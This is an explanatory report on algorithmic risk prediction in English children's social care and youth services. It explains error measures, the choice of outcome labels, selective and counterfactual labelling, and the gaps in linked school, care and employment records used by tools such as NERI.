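# Algorithmic risk prediction in children's social care and youth services

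## What the systems do and how their errors are counted

Algorithmic risk prediction in children's services uses records about children and their families to estimate how likely each child is to experience a later event, such as a child protection plan or a long spell out of education and work after the age of 16. Most of the records are administrative data, which public bodies collect to run services rather than for research. Examples include school registers, benefit claims and social work case files. Staff compare each estimate with a cut-off, then look more closely at the children who score above it or offer them help.

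Risk prediction is older than machine learning. *Ethics review of machine learning in children's social care* (Leslie, Holmes and colleagues, 2020) traces some of the first risk assessments to public health, where researchers tried to predict illness across whole populations. Child welfare adopted the method to make judgements about individual families.

### The levels of support in England

Schools, nurseries, health services, youth clubs and family hubs are open to every family, and their staff are often the first to notice that something is wrong. The next level is early help, which is voluntary council support for families whose needs fall below the threshold for statutory social work. Above that threshold, a child is "in need" under the Children Act 1989. This category covers disabled children, and children who are unlikely to reach or keep a reasonable standard of health or development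 without council services.

If a council has reason to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm, section 47 of the same Act requires it to investigate. If the investigation confirms the concern, the child may go on a child protection plan. The last level is care. A looked-after child is one the council has accommodated for more than 24 hours continuously, or one who is under a care order or a placement order (which lets the council place a child for adoption).

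Only a small share of children are at any statutory level at one time. On 31 March 2025 England had 402,400 children in need, about one child in 30, according to the Department for Education's *Children in need* statistics. That total includes children in care and the 49,400 children on protection plans, about one in 250. Care is the last level, but it has more children than protection plans do. A year later councils were looking after 82,910 children, or 69 in every 10,000, according to the Department for Education's *Children looked after in England including adoptions* (2026).

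The lower boundaries are changing because councils are to combine targeted (more intensive) early help with support for children in need in a single service called Family Help, under the statutory guidance *Working together to safeguard children 2026* (2026). According to *The Families First Partnership (FFP) Programme Guide* (2026), the Department for Education expects every area to have Family Help fully running by the end of March 2027, and families will still have to consent to it.

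Councils have a separate legal duty to identify teenagers who may drop out of education. Young people not in education, employment or training are officially called NEET, and councils and schools spot likely cases using a list of characteristics called risk of NEET indicators, or RONI. The help offered is usually mild, such as careers guidance or a mentor. Becoming NEET is also much more common than being put on a child protection plan. Youth Futures Foundation's *NEET Prevention through Early Risk Identification*, published in April 2026, follows pupils who were in Year 11 in 2010/11 and 2011/12. Of those who had never been in care, 12% later spent 12 continuous months NEET between the ages of 16 and 24, compared with 52% of those who had been in care.

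### Why councils want predictions

Advocates usually say that demand is rising, staff are scarce and help arrives too late. The rate of children in need has barely changed, from 330.1 per 10,000 in 2020 to 330.3 in 2025, but the number in care, the most expensive level of support, has grown. Horton and Franklin (2026), in *Rebalancing the system*, count 25% more looked-after children in 2025 than in 2011, while the child population grew by 7%. A child in care now costs a council over £100,000 a year on average. Late intervention, which they define to include care, child protection and youth justice, made up 82% of councils' spending on children's services in 2024/25, up from 62% in 2010/11. Over the same period, spending on early intervention fell from £4.4 billion to £2.5 billion after inflation.

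A tool that might find families before they need the most expensive services is appealing. But a prediction helps only if there is a service to offer, and the services that would receive these families have shrunk. The government has promised more than £2.4 billion over three years to rebuild them.

The local government workforce fell by 27% between December 2010 and December 2025, and the Institute for Government's *Fixing the children's social care market* links the cuts to weaker analytical capacity. Councils therefore have fewer people to sift cases by hand, which is a reason to use predictive models, but also fewer who could build a model or check one bought from a supplier. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026) reports that only a third of 110 councils surveyed in late 2025 had staff using statistical analysis such as regression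 on children's data. In the same survey, 79% of councils used AI in children's services, but that figure is a poor guide to how many predict risk, because more than half of the AI users had Magic Notes, a tool that writes up social workers' conversations.

Leslie and colleagues list motives unrelated to money, such as greater consistency between social workers, clearer reasons for decisions and support for staff who lack training. In July 2019 they held a discussion with 31 people from councils, government, research and companies, where some participants asked whether councils were turning to machine learning to cope with austerity.

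### Where a prediction can enter

The broadest use is to screen a whole population, most of whom have never met a social worker. The NEET Early Risk Index (NERI), commissioned by Youth Futures Foundation, would do this for every state school pupil in England from Year 6, when children are 10 or 11. Screening can also use a rule instead of a model, with one main indicator and a couple of conditions. The Department for Education's programme guide describes live attendance data as one of the best early-warning indicators of need, and says areas should routinely assess a family for Family Help when a pupil misses more school than they attend, faces barriers outside school and has no social worker.

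A tool can also score referrals to help staff decide which to assess and in what order. A referral is a request for social care services for a child who is not currently in need. Councils received 632,800 referrals in the year to March 2025, with 28% coming from the police and 21% from schools. Staff closed 6.5% without an assessment, and assessed another 30.8% and found the child was not in need.

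At a later stage, a model can predict whether a known case will get worse. Sanders's *We need to talk about machine learning* describes how the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the UK government, tried to predict which cases would escalate after councils had assessed and closed them. The same question applies to open cases.

Some uses of predictive analytics apply to whole services or areas rather than to a particular child. *Beware the algorithm* (Burke, Knowles and Ashworth, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of predictive analytics in children's services and found interest in resource allocation and service design as well as in screening and decision support. A forecast of how many families in a district will need help next year can be wrong without anyone visiting the wrong family.

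### Counts, weighted scores and machine learning

The simplest tool counts risk factors. A council lists factors such as poor attendance, low attainment and exclusion, gives a point for each, and flags pupils who reach a set total. The Department for Education publishes a standard set of NEET indicators that councils can adapt, typically for use from Year 10. Anyone can work out the count by hand and see why a pupil was flagged, but its weakness is that it gives every factor the same weight.

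A weighted score counts some factors more heavily than others. NERI's developers at the National Centre for Social Research estimated its weights from the records of more than a million children who left school between 2010 and 2012. With other factors held constant in Year 11, having ever been in care multiplied the risk of a year spent NEET by 2.9, while one or two years of eligibility for free school meals multiplied it by 1.8. A simple count would give each of these factors one point. Falling below the expected standard in maths tests at the end of primary school roughly doubled the risk, while falling below it in reading multiplied the risk by about 1.3. The final score runs from 0 to 100.

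Experts can also set weights by agreement instead of fitting them to data. Leslie and colleagues call these tools consensus-based, and call tools with statistically derived weights actuarial. They report that in the United States, actuarial tools have been as accurate as, and sometimes more accurate than, both consensus-based tools and social workers' own judgement.

Machine-learning models are usually built through supervised learning. Developers supply many past cases, each with a label (the recorded outcome that the model is to predict), and an algorithm searches for the combinations of inputs that best reproduce the labels. It might find, for instance, that absence is a much stronger warning for children who have just changed school, even if nobody had thought to include that combination. The line between machine learning and weighted scores is blurry, since a regression also learns its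 weights from labelled past cases and many people count it as machine learning. In practice, the two differ in how many variables interact and how hard it is to trace a score back to its causes. Sanders reports that machine learning beat traditional statistics in the Behavioural Insights Team's study, but he also thinks more basic analysis will do just as well in many cases.

All of these tools produce a number for each child, so the same error measures, such as the false positive rate, apply to paper checklists and machine-learning models alike.

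### Counting the errors

Take an invented group of 1,000 children, 50 of whom will go on to have the outcome. The base rate, meaning the share of a population that has the outcome, is 5%. A model scores everyone, and staff flag each child whose score is above a chosen threshold. Suppose the result looks like this:

| | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
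| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of children with the outcome whom the model flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share of that same group whom the model misses, 10 out of 50, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of children *without* the outcome whom the model flags, 95 out of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged children who have the outcome, 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

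People often confuse the last two. A false positive rate of 10% sounds as if one flag in ten is wrong, but here seven in ten are. The two rates have different denominators, and the children without the outcome outnumber the others by 19 to one, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the 50. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

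Holding recall at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%, and changing only the base rate, gives the following:

| Base rate | Right flags per 1,000 children | Wrong flags per 1,000 children | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (share of children on a protection plan) | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| 3.3% (share of children in need) | 26 | 97 | 21% |
| 5% (the invented example) | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% (an invented pool of referrals) | 160 | 80 | 67% |

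The first two rows use the share of children at each level on a single day. The chance of reaching that level at some point over several years would be higher. Even so, the table shows much of the reason that screening a population differs from sorting referrals. Serious outcomes should be more common among referred children, because someone has already worried about them, so the same error rates would make a larger share of flags correct. In practice, a model's error rates would probably change too, because referred children are more alike than children in general and therefore harder to tell apart.

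Overall accuracy, the share of all children whom the model classifies correctly, does not show any of this. In the example it is 89.5%, because the model classifies 40 plus 855 children correctly. A model that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate but would identify none of the children who have the outcome. For a rare outcome, an accuracy figure is close to worthless without the other measures.

Flags with low precision can still be useful. A flagged child in the example has a 30% chance of the outcome, six times the average, while an unflagged child has a chance of just over 1%. Whether 30% is high enough depends on what action follows a flag.

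Staff can also move the threshold without changing the model. Suppose the council has time to contact only 50 families and raises the cut-off until the model flags 50 children, 25 of them correctly. Precision rises to 50% and the false positive rate drops below 3%, but recall falls from 80% to 50%. Going back to the lower threshold finds 15 more children but adds 70 wrong flags, nearly five for each extra child.

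Because the rates change with the threshold, researchers often report a measure that does not depend on it. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen child with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen child without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Joining the points for the invented model's two thresholds and the ends of the curve with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.86, which many researchers would call good, even though 70% of the model's flags were wrong at the lower threshold. The AUC does not reflect how rare the outcome is, because it compares children in pairs, one with the outcome and one without.

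A model can rank children correctly and still give them the wrong risks. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates observed later. Among children to whom a calibrated model gives a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 should have the outcome. If a developer halved all of that model's predictions, the order of the children and the AUC would stay the same, but the predicted risks would be too low. This matters when a social worker reads the score as a probability. Scores on a scale of 0 to 100 also call for caution, because a 68 may not mean a 68% chance.

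Burke and colleagues found that 37 studies gave limited information on how most of their models were developed or on the models' error rates. They also found that the studies rarely examined the harm caused by false positives.

### What a wrong flag or a missed child can cost

Leslie and colleagues note that wrong flags can stigmatise families, cause them stress, intrude on their privacy and waste staff time. False negatives can leave a child without the protection they need. The amount of harm depends greatly on how the system is used. A teenager whom a NEET score flags wrongly may get a mentor they did not need. If each of the 95 wrong flags in the example led to a social care assessment, 95 families would go through a process that took a median of 33 days in 2025, and the council would need to find social workers to carry it out.

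A teacher or police officer can still refer a child whom the model misses. The danger to that child is greater if staff take a low score as reassurance, or if the council moves people from ordinary casework to following up flags.

A model's errors should be compared with those of the present system. In the year to March 2025, 37% of referrals ended with no further action or with an assessment that the child was not in need. Read loosely as a measure of precision, that gives about 63%, well above the invented model's 30%, but the people referring had usually seen the child or the family, and the two figures measure different outcomes. Recall is harder to estimate because nobody has a reliable count of the children who needed help but whom no one referred. Leslie and colleagues say the lack of data on how common maltreatment is in the general population is an obstacle to judging the accuracy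 of any risk tool.

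## Choosing the outcome to predict

A supervised model learns to predict only its label, the outcome recorded in its training data. Councils usually want to know which children need help, but no database records need directly. Developers therefore have to choose a recorded outcome as a proxy, and a model can predict that outcome well while being a poor guide to need.

A checklist can be built without choosing an outcome to predict, but then nobody can tell whether it works. Blackpool Council's version of RONI counts 15 indicators for each pupil, and caseworkers offer support to those with seven or more. *NEET Risk Index* (Addario, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that people there tried to find out whether high-scoring pupils later became NEET (not in education, employment or training), but could not establish what most of them did after 16. It is therefore unclear whether seven is a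 sensible cut-off.

Most labels in use record a later event in the young person's life, a decision by staff, or a later contact with services.

### A later event: 12 months NEET

Addario and colleagues, who built NERI, chose a long spell out of work and education as their label. No single record shows this, so they worked it out month by month from the end of Year 11, stopping at the first step that gave an answer:

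1. If student records show the person in further or higher education or training, the month is not NEET.
2. If benefit records show a claim for out-of-work benefits, the month is NEET.
3. If tax records show income from a job, the month is not NEET.
4. If the council's tracking data list the person as NEET, the month is NEET.
5. If the person is on a course with no recorded end date, the month is not NEET. Otherwise it is NEET.

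Someone who works and claims benefits in the same month counts as NEET, because the benefits check comes before the employment check. The team adapted its method from the Department for Education's *Characteristics of young people who are long-term NEET* (2018), which put benefits ahead of both education and employment. It therefore counted a college student with a benefits claim as NEET, whereas NERI does not.

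A bigger difference is that the Department for Education classed people who appear in no record as "Unknown", whereas step five classes them as NEET. Read literally, the steps would count someone who emigrated at 19 as long-term NEET a year later. Council tracking is little help because it mainly covers ages 16 to 19 and, according to Explore Education Statistics' *NEET age 16 to 24 methodology*, depends on how well each council collects its data. Addario and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always tell why people entered or left the records.

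They then required 12 NEET months in a row because they wanted to capture spells likely to damage later earnings. Illness, travel, volunteering, pregnancy or a short period of caring can take someone out of work for six or eight months without much lasting effect. However, the label misses people who are repeatedly out of work for shorter periods. Blackpool staff described young adults moving in and out of seasonal hospitality jobs, and someone who worked every summer and was NEET every winter would never meet the threshold.

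In *The Long-term NEET Population*, the charity Impetus argues that most young people who become NEET stay NEET for a long time, so there is little reason to wait before helping them. A 12-month label affects which pupils the model is trained to identify, but it doesn't delay help, because the model makes its prediction while the pupil is still at school.

How NEET is defined also affects how common the outcome is. *Risk factors for becoming NEET* (2026) counted NEET spells of six months or more among 4,417 survey respondents who turned 24 in 2022/23. Warburton et al. (2024) counted any NEET entry in the year after Year 11 among 8,118 young people in Bradford.

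| Source | Age | What counts as NEET | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Education | Mostly 18 at the start of the year | At least one month in the year | 20.5% |
| Department for Education | Mostly 18 at the start of the year | All 12 months of the year | 4.8% |
| Warburton et al. | 16–17 | Any NEET entry in the year | 8.5% |
| *Risk factors for becoming NEET* | 17–19 | A spell of six months or more | 12% |
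| *Risk factors for becoming NEET* | 20–24 | A spell of six months or more | 29% |
| Addario and colleagues | 16–24 | 12 consecutive months | 12% |

Only the first two rows can be compared directly, because the others also differ in cohort, place or records. The 29% in the table covers years that include the pandemic, which NERI's developers chose their cohorts to avoid. With the recall and false positive rate of the earlier invented model, precision would be 29% for the all-year label and 67% for the one-month label. A supplier could more than double the precision of its flags by choosing an easier definition of NEET, without finding anyone in more serious trouble. The real gap in precision would probably be smaller, because short spells are likely to be harder to predict than long ones.

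Even a good NEET label gives little information about why someone is out of work. A year spent caring for a disabled parent counts the same as a year of unsuccessful job applications. Any job also counts as a success, however few hours it offers.

### A decision by staff: the result of triage

*Identifying Early Help Referrals for Local Authorities with Machine Learning* (Lima Neto, Bailiss and colleagues, 2023) used a label that takes much less time to collect. It drew on 14,360 records of children whom Leicestershire County Council assessed for early help between April 2019 and August 2022. Staff had sorted the children into three categories. A third got early help support, the most intensive option. 57% got "some action", such as group activities, a holiday scheme or a referral to an outside organisation, and 10% got no action.

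This label measures what staff decided with the information and services they had at the time. Lima Neto and colleagues describe a true positive for their early help model as a young person whom the model identified and who "required" that support, but the records show only that staff chose it. If the early help team was full and a family got a place at a holiday club instead, the label is "some action", and the model learns to score similar families as needing less.

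Children who got "some action" were slightly older than the others, averaging 9.3 years against 8.5. The difference might reflect different needs or the ages the clubs catered for, and the label can't be used to tell which.

A model trained on triage decisions could still make triage faster, or more consistent between teams. But testing it against those decisions cannot show that its predictions are better than the staff's judgement, because every disagreement with them counts as the model's error.

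### A later contact: escalation to a protection plan

A label recorded after the decision can sometimes show that staff were wrong. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) describes models for eight outcomes in four local authorities. Each model predicted whether a case would later escalate, starting from a point where a social worker was deciding whether to intervene and how intensively. If a council closes a case and the child is on a protection plan six months later, the closure is at least worth reviewing.

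Contact with services is an imperfect measure of harm. A protection plan appears in the records only if someone reports a problem and the council confirms it. Using these plans as the outcome misses harm that nobody reports, and can miss harm to children whose families have moved to another council's area. A family that already sees a social worker and a probation officer also has more people who might report it than a family with the same problems and no professionals involved.

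American call-screening tools often predict whether someone will refer the child to the hotline again, but a second referral is hard to interpret. It might mean that the first response failed, or that a grandparent who found it useful has asked for more help.

### Children who have no label

Triage results exist only for children whom staff assessed. In Leicestershire, another 23,420 young people aged 18 and under had never been referred, a larger group than the one the models were trained on. Lima Neto and colleagues call them a blind spot because some of them possibly should have been referred.

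The same researchers suggest that a model could eventually help find children who need support but have not been referred. Their labels are weakest for this use. Nine in ten of the assessed children got some kind of help, so the training data include few children who needed none, while the unreferred group probably contains many. The model's scores could therefore be much too high for unreferred children. It could also miss kinds of need that rarely lead to a referral. Labelling all 23,420 unreferred children as "no action" would make things worse, because it would train the model to treat children whom adults overlook as not needing help.

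The problem also affects tools that sort referrals. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) examines 83,311 referrals to the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, between 2010 and 2014. Each referral had over 800 variables, but the outcome, removal from home within 730 days, was available only for referrals that call workers had chosen to investigate. The paper tests a partial remedy that adds training examples based on decisions staff make consistently. This seems reasonable where staff are right, but it would also copy any mistake they all make.

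NEET labels suffer much less from this, because benefit and tax records cover young people whether or not anyone ever assessed them.

### How successful help changes the label

Suppose 100 children have similar records, and 40 would go on a protection plan without help. Staff recognise the pattern and help all 100, and only 20 go on a plan. A model trained on these outcomes would estimate a 20% risk for similar children and rank them below another group who got no help and had a 30% risk. If the council then moves its help to the second group, the first group's risk goes back up to 40%.

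*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes the mistake formally. Let *X* be the information about a child, *Y* the recorded outcome, and *Y*⁰ the outcome the child would have had without the intervention. An ordinary model estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome for such children under past staff decisions. A council deciding whether to intervene needs E[*Y*⁰ | *X*], the average outcome without the intervention. The two averages differ most for the children who benefit most from help.

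Their solution is to train the model only on cases that did not get the intervention, which in their study meant calls that staff did not investigate. This works under three conditions:

- Investigating one family does not change another family's outcome.
- Every kind of case had some chance of going without an investigation.
- The data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

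The last condition is the hardest to meet, and no test can confirm it. If call workers acted on fear in a caller's voice without recording it, the calls they didn't act on were safer than they look in the data, and the model will underestimate the risk in the calls they did act on.

Ordinary testing can also hide the problem. If a model correctly estimates the risk children would face without help, comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes will make it seem to overestimate risk for those whom staff helped successfully. Coston and colleagues instead estimate what would have happened to those children without help, combining a model of the outcome with a model of who got the intervention. The estimate is valid if either model is correct, provided the three conditions are met.

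NERI may contain an example. Pupils with specific learning difficulties, such as dyslexia, had 17% lower odds of a long NEET spell than pupils with no special needs, with other factors held constant. Addario and colleagues suggest that early, targeted support might be the reason. If so, the index gives these pupils a lower score partly because schools helped earlier pupils like them, and a council that cut the support because of the low scores would remove the cause of the low risk.

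### Who is at risk and who would benefit

Even a perfect estimate of risk without help does not show whom the help would change. Take an invented council with 100 mentoring places and two groups of 100 teenagers:

| Group | Long-term NEET without a mentor | Long-term NEET with a mentor | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Lower risk | 30 | 15 | 15 |

Allocating mentors by risk score would send them all to the first group and prevent five cases, whereas sending them to the second group would prevent 15. The useful quantity to predict is the expected benefit, E[*Y*⁰ − *Y*¹ | *X*], where *Y*⁰ is the outcome without help and *Y*¹ is the outcome with it. A group can have a high *Y*⁰ and a *Y*¹ that is almost as high. In NERI's data, 71% of young people with profound, multiple or severe learning difficulties had a 12-month NEET spell, and a few sessions with a mentor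 would be unlikely to reduce that figure much.

The factors in a risk score also do not show what to change. Sottini, Hutton and colleagues (2025), in *Educational and Psychosocial Factors*, found that studies often could not establish that a risk factor caused young people to become NEET, except for attainment and aspirations. Eligibility for free school meals raises a pupil's NERI score, but withdrawing the meals would not improve the pupil's job prospects.

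Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, tested how much benefit is lost in practice by targeting people by risk. They used data from five randomised trials: grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, smaller kindergarten classes in Tennessee, and treatments for sore throats after surgery and for headaches. In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain, and the job training trial showed no such trend. Targeting by risk tended to do better than choosing at random, though not by a statistically clear margin.

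Targeting by predicted benefit clearly outperformed targeting by risk in only one of the five trials, which tested class sizes. The others had too little data, or data with too little detail, to predict who would benefit. When Sharma and Wilder simulated a much more accurate predictor by giving it part of the outcome data in advance, targeting by benefit did better in all five. It usually still did better when they deliberately biased the data and when they gave extra weight to people at high risk.

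None of these trials involved social care, so they are only a rough guide. But they suggest that a council without good evidence on its own mentoring scheme has little choice but to use risk, and that it would gain a lot from collecting such evidence. A council with more eligible pupils than mentors could allocate some places by lottery and compare the pupils who got a place with those who didn't. It would also need to record who had a mentor, because NEET records don't show this.

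In child protection, however, risk is the right thing to predict even if it is a poor guide to benefit, because a council cannot leave a child in danger just because another family would respond better to a social worker. A decision-maker might also think that the worst-off teenagers have the strongest claim to a mentor, regardless of how much they are likely to benefit. That view is defensible, but a council that acts on it should say so, since people will otherwise assume that the score identifies the teenagers whom mentoring helps most.

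### How early to predict

Blackpool's checklist measures risk at age 16, and all the frontline staff Addario and colleagues spoke to thought this was too late. By then pupils are about to leave school, which is the main place where staff can find and reach them. The staff said many warning signs appear much earlier, such as poor reading at the end of primary school. The national RONI tool that the Department for Education added to council tracking systems in 2025 does not solve this, because its earliest information comes from Years 10 and 11.

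NERI therefore has a separate model for each year from Year 6 to Year 11. The earlier models are less accurate, partly because they lack GCSE results, the strongest predictor.

Results from Bradford illustrate an extreme form of early prediction. Warburton et al. compared teachers' assessments of children aged four and five with the same children's NEET records at 16 and 17. Of the children who had not reached a "good level of development", 11% were later NEET, compared with 4% of those who had. They think the assessment could serve as an early indicator of risk. Used alone as a flag, it would have identified 546 of the 686 young people who became NEET (80% recall). But it would have flagged 60% of all the children, and 89% of those flagged did not become NEET.

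Whether it matters that a model flags children who would never have become NEET (not in education, employment or training) depends on the help offered. Extra language teaching for a whole reception class does some good even for those children, and it doesn't require singling out any five-year-old as a future problem. Assigning a caseworker to every flagged child would be wasteful and probably unwelcome.

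Early prediction also relies on older data. To link Year 6 records to outcomes up to age 24, NERI's developers had to use pupils who were in Year 6 in 2005/06 and 2006/07. A child in Year 6 in 2025/26 therefore gets a score based on pupils who were in Year 6 about 20 years earlier, before the pandemic and when primary school test results used a different system. A label that stopped at 18 would let developers use more recent pupils, but would miss anyone whose first long spell out of work came later.

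## Assembling school, care and employment records

Once developers have chosen an outcome, they need records of who had it and records of the same people when they were younger. In England, schools, councils and central government keep these records in separate systems.

### The main datasets

The National Pupil Database holds the exam results, absences, exclusions, special educational needs, ethnicity and free school meal eligibility of pupils in England's state schools. School staff enter most of this information and compile a census return once a term. Councils then pass the data to the Department for Education, as Addario and colleagues describe.

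After Year 11, the main council record is the National Client Caseload Information System (NCCIS), which combines the databases councils use to track what teenagers are doing. The Department for Education's *Participation in education, training and NEET age 16 to 17 by local authority* lists what councils must supply: each young person's name and address, characteristics such as disability, plans for after Year 11, current activity, and the date someone last confirmed that activity. Councils report every month on everyone aged 16 or 17, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Young People*. They also report on people up to 25 who have an education, health and care plan, a legal document setting out support for complex special needs.

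Longitudinal Education Outcomes (LEO) links the school records to college, university, tax and benefit records, which NERI's developers used to work out who became NEET.

Council case files contain the most detail and are the least standardised. They hold referrals, assessments, plans and notes by social workers and early help staff. Councils send a standard extract to the Department for Education every year in the children in need census, which recently began to cover early help too.

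### Linking them

Schools identify pupils by a pupil number, while tax and benefit offices use National Insurance numbers, so linking their records means matching people on details such as name, date of birth, sex and postcode. The match can fail if a teenager changes surname or moves house, and a person whose tax record is missed looks the same in the linked data as someone with no job.

A shared identifier makes records easier to link but doesn't remove the gaps. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) joined two files from an American child welfare agency that used the same family number in both. Case notes existed for 471 families and a record of how the case ended for 339, but only 277 had both. Some of the other families were still receiving services.

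Addario and colleagues could estimate NERI's weights from the version of LEO that researchers use, but that version does not identify pupils or schools, so nobody can look up a current pupil's score in it. A council has to rebuild every indicator from its own records, and it needs a lawful basis for doing so. The Year 11 score needs absences and suspensions for each year since Year 6, and a council may not have that history for a pupil who arrived from abroad or from a private school.

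Addario and colleagues considered using a survey linked to school records instead, but concluded that it would include only a handful of children in need and might leave out some councils altogether. The survey sample in *Risk factors for becoming NEET* shrank from 13,100 teenagers to the 4,417 who took part in every wave needed and agreed to let researchers link their records. But surveys can cover things that schools do not record. In the same data, teenagers who did no sport, music, clubs or other leisure activities were 10 percentage points more likely to become NEET between the ages of 20 and 24, with other factors held constant.

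Administrative data leave people out too. NERI's 1,090,555 pupils, plus 35,154 whom the team removed because of missing information, equal about 92% of the births in the relevant years. Private schools probably account for most of the gap. Addario and colleagues think most of the removed pupils were educated at home, and Blackpool staff considered home-educated children especially likely to become NEET.

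### What creates each record

Every item in these datasets starts with an adult's action, such as marking a register or signing a form, so the record reflects both the child and the adult or service that made it.

School staff take an attendance register each morning and afternoon. NERI reduces a year of these marks to one yes-or-no indicator of whether the pupil missed at least 10% of sessions. A child who missed 12% while recovering from surgery and a child who missed 60% because they were afraid of a classmate both get a yes. The record can also stop just as things get worse. Blackpool staff said that some parents take children out of school to avoid fines for absence or follow-up by caseworkers, after which no more absences are recorded.

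A headteacher who suspends a pupil sends them home for a fixed period, usually a few days. One head may suspend a pupil for behaviour that another would punish with a detention, so a suspension reflects the school's discipline policy as well as the pupil's behaviour. Suspension rates also differ between groups of pupils. Blackpool staff said that an old suspension may mean little if the pupil has since settled, which is a reason to record the year of each suspension.

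Special needs enter the records when a school decides to give a pupil extra support or, for more complex needs, when the council assesses the child and issues a plan. This can happen years after the difficulty began. Among NERI's pupils, the number whose latest recorded need was autism rose from 6,840 in Year 6 to 9,921 in Year 10. Autism begins in early childhood, so most of the extra 3,081 pupils were presumably autistic in Year 6 too. The Year 6 model treated them as having a different need or none.

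A pupil usually becomes eligible for free school meals when the family receives certain benefits and someone applies. The school census records eligibility on a single day. Recorded eligibility is a reasonable sign of low income, but it misses poor families who do not apply and those who earn slightly too much. Ministers can also change the income limit, and in 2025 the government announced that all children in households on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, would qualify from September 2026. Unless a council separates the newly eligible pupils from the rest, a child's NERI score could rise without any change in the family's circumstances.

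A care record begins when a child becomes looked after. This usually reflects serious trouble at home, but it also depends on the council's thresholds. NERI's indicator is yes for any pupil who spent at least one day in care between Year 6 and Year 11. A weekend with an emergency foster carer therefore counts the same as five years in a children's home, and a child who left care at eight is marked no.

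### What NERI had to leave out

Addario and colleagues started with a longer list of risk factors, drawn from earlier research and from their interviews in Blackpool. They dropped several because the records were too poor:

| Factor | Where a record might exist | Why the team dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Only where it counted as a disability or a reason for absence | Unreliable, with many gaps |
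| Home education | NCCIS, from age 15 | Too many gaps, and no way to tell home-educated pupils from people who had left the system |
| Offending | NCCIS, from age 15 | Many gaps |
| Child in need status | National Pupil Database | Too little data for the years studied |
| School moves | Changes in a pupil's school identifier | Few moves, and too many assumptions needed to identify them |
| Education outside mainstream schools | School census | Very few recorded cases |

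Because child in need status was lost, NERI cannot distinguish a teenager who lives at home on a child protection plan from a classmate with matching school records who has never met a social worker. Mental health may be the more serious omission, because it is an increasingly common reason for being NEET. Addario and colleagues think the special needs indicators capture some of it indirectly.

Some of these gaps come from the period the data cover rather than the subject itself. *Risk factors for becoming NEET* studied pupils who finished Year 11 about four years later, and identified those who changed school during their GCSE years. These pupils were more likely to be NEET at 17 to 19, before adjusting for other factors. A new version of NERI could probably include both school moves and child in need status.

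Blackpool's own checklist covers mental health, substance abuse and contact with the youth offending team, all of which NERI lacks, but it relies on schools to fill in a spreadsheet. Staff told Addario and colleagues that they often entered indicators from memory, with pastoral teams trying to recall every pupil's circumstances. Some schools lacked the data or time to take part, and the finished dataset covered 70% to 90% of pupils.

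Teachers working from memory probably remember visible problems, such as a pupil throwing a chair, better than they remember that a pupil has stopped talking. In a simple count, a forgotten indicator looks the same as one that does not apply, so a quiet pupil can get a low total for either reason. Schools with the least time for the spreadsheet may also have more pupils who need help, in which case the missing 10–30% would include many of the teenagers the checklist is meant to find. NERI gives up some of Blackpool's breadth to use records that every state school has to keep. I think that is sensible for a national score, but the score leaves out things a caseworker may know, such as a pupil's depression.

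### When the outcome is missing

Developers need data on outcomes as well as risk factors, but councils lose track of many teenagers once they leave school. *Councils ordered to improve tracking of 'phantom NEETs'* (Patel, 2026) reports that councils did not know what 32,100 people aged 16 and 17 were doing. For comparison, Public Sector Executive cites an official estimate that about 57,000 people of that age are NEET. The Education Secretary told 26 councils, each unable to account for at least 3% of its teenagers, to agree improvement plans within six months.

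North Lincolnshire is the extreme case. In early 2026 it recorded 1.1% of its 16 and 17-year-olds as NEET and did not know what another 48.3% were doing. The Department for Education attributes the missing information to technical and processing issues. The NEET rate is 49% if an analyst counts the unknown teenagers as NEET, 1% if the analyst counts them as not NEET, and 2% if the analyst leaves them out.

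Other councils' figures change too quickly for the teenagers themselves to be the likely cause. The share who were NEET or whose activity was unknown rose by 12.7 percentage points in a year in Somerset, to 20.5%, and fell by 8.7 points in Dudley, to 12.7%. Dudley had previously lost track of more than one in five, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Government should force councils to tackle huge gaps in local knowledge* (2026). A model trained only on council tracking data could easily treat differences in record-keeping as differences in risk.

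Leaving out everyone with an unknown outcome does not solve this, because a teenager who has left home and does not answer the phone is both harder to trace and more likely to be NEET than one on a college register. LEO fills some of these gaps, but few 16-year-olds can claim out-of-work benefits, so council tracking matters most at the youngest ages.

Alongside the improvement plans, the government announced a new tool to flag teenagers at risk of dropping out. The same gaps will make the tool hard to test.

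### What to do with the gaps

If a council has no attendance figure for a nine-year-old, developers can drop the child from the data. This is simple, but children with many gaps in their records have often moved, arrived from abroad or spent time out of school. Developers can also impute the figure, which means estimating it from children whose other records are similar, but this works badly if the reason for the gap is itself a warning sign. They can also enter a zero, or add a yes-or-no column to show whether the figure is real, as opposed to missing or not applicable.

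Lima Neto and colleagues combined several of these in Leicestershire. They began with 15,976 records, in which 5.4% of the values were missing and another 20.3% did not apply, such as NEET status for a child under 16. They removed every record with more than 30% of its values missing, about a tenth of the total. In the rest, they replaced missing values with zero and added a marker where a value did not apply. They dropped the first language field because 29% of its entries were missing. They had tried imputation in earlier work but found no suitable method, and they thought it more ethical not to guess.

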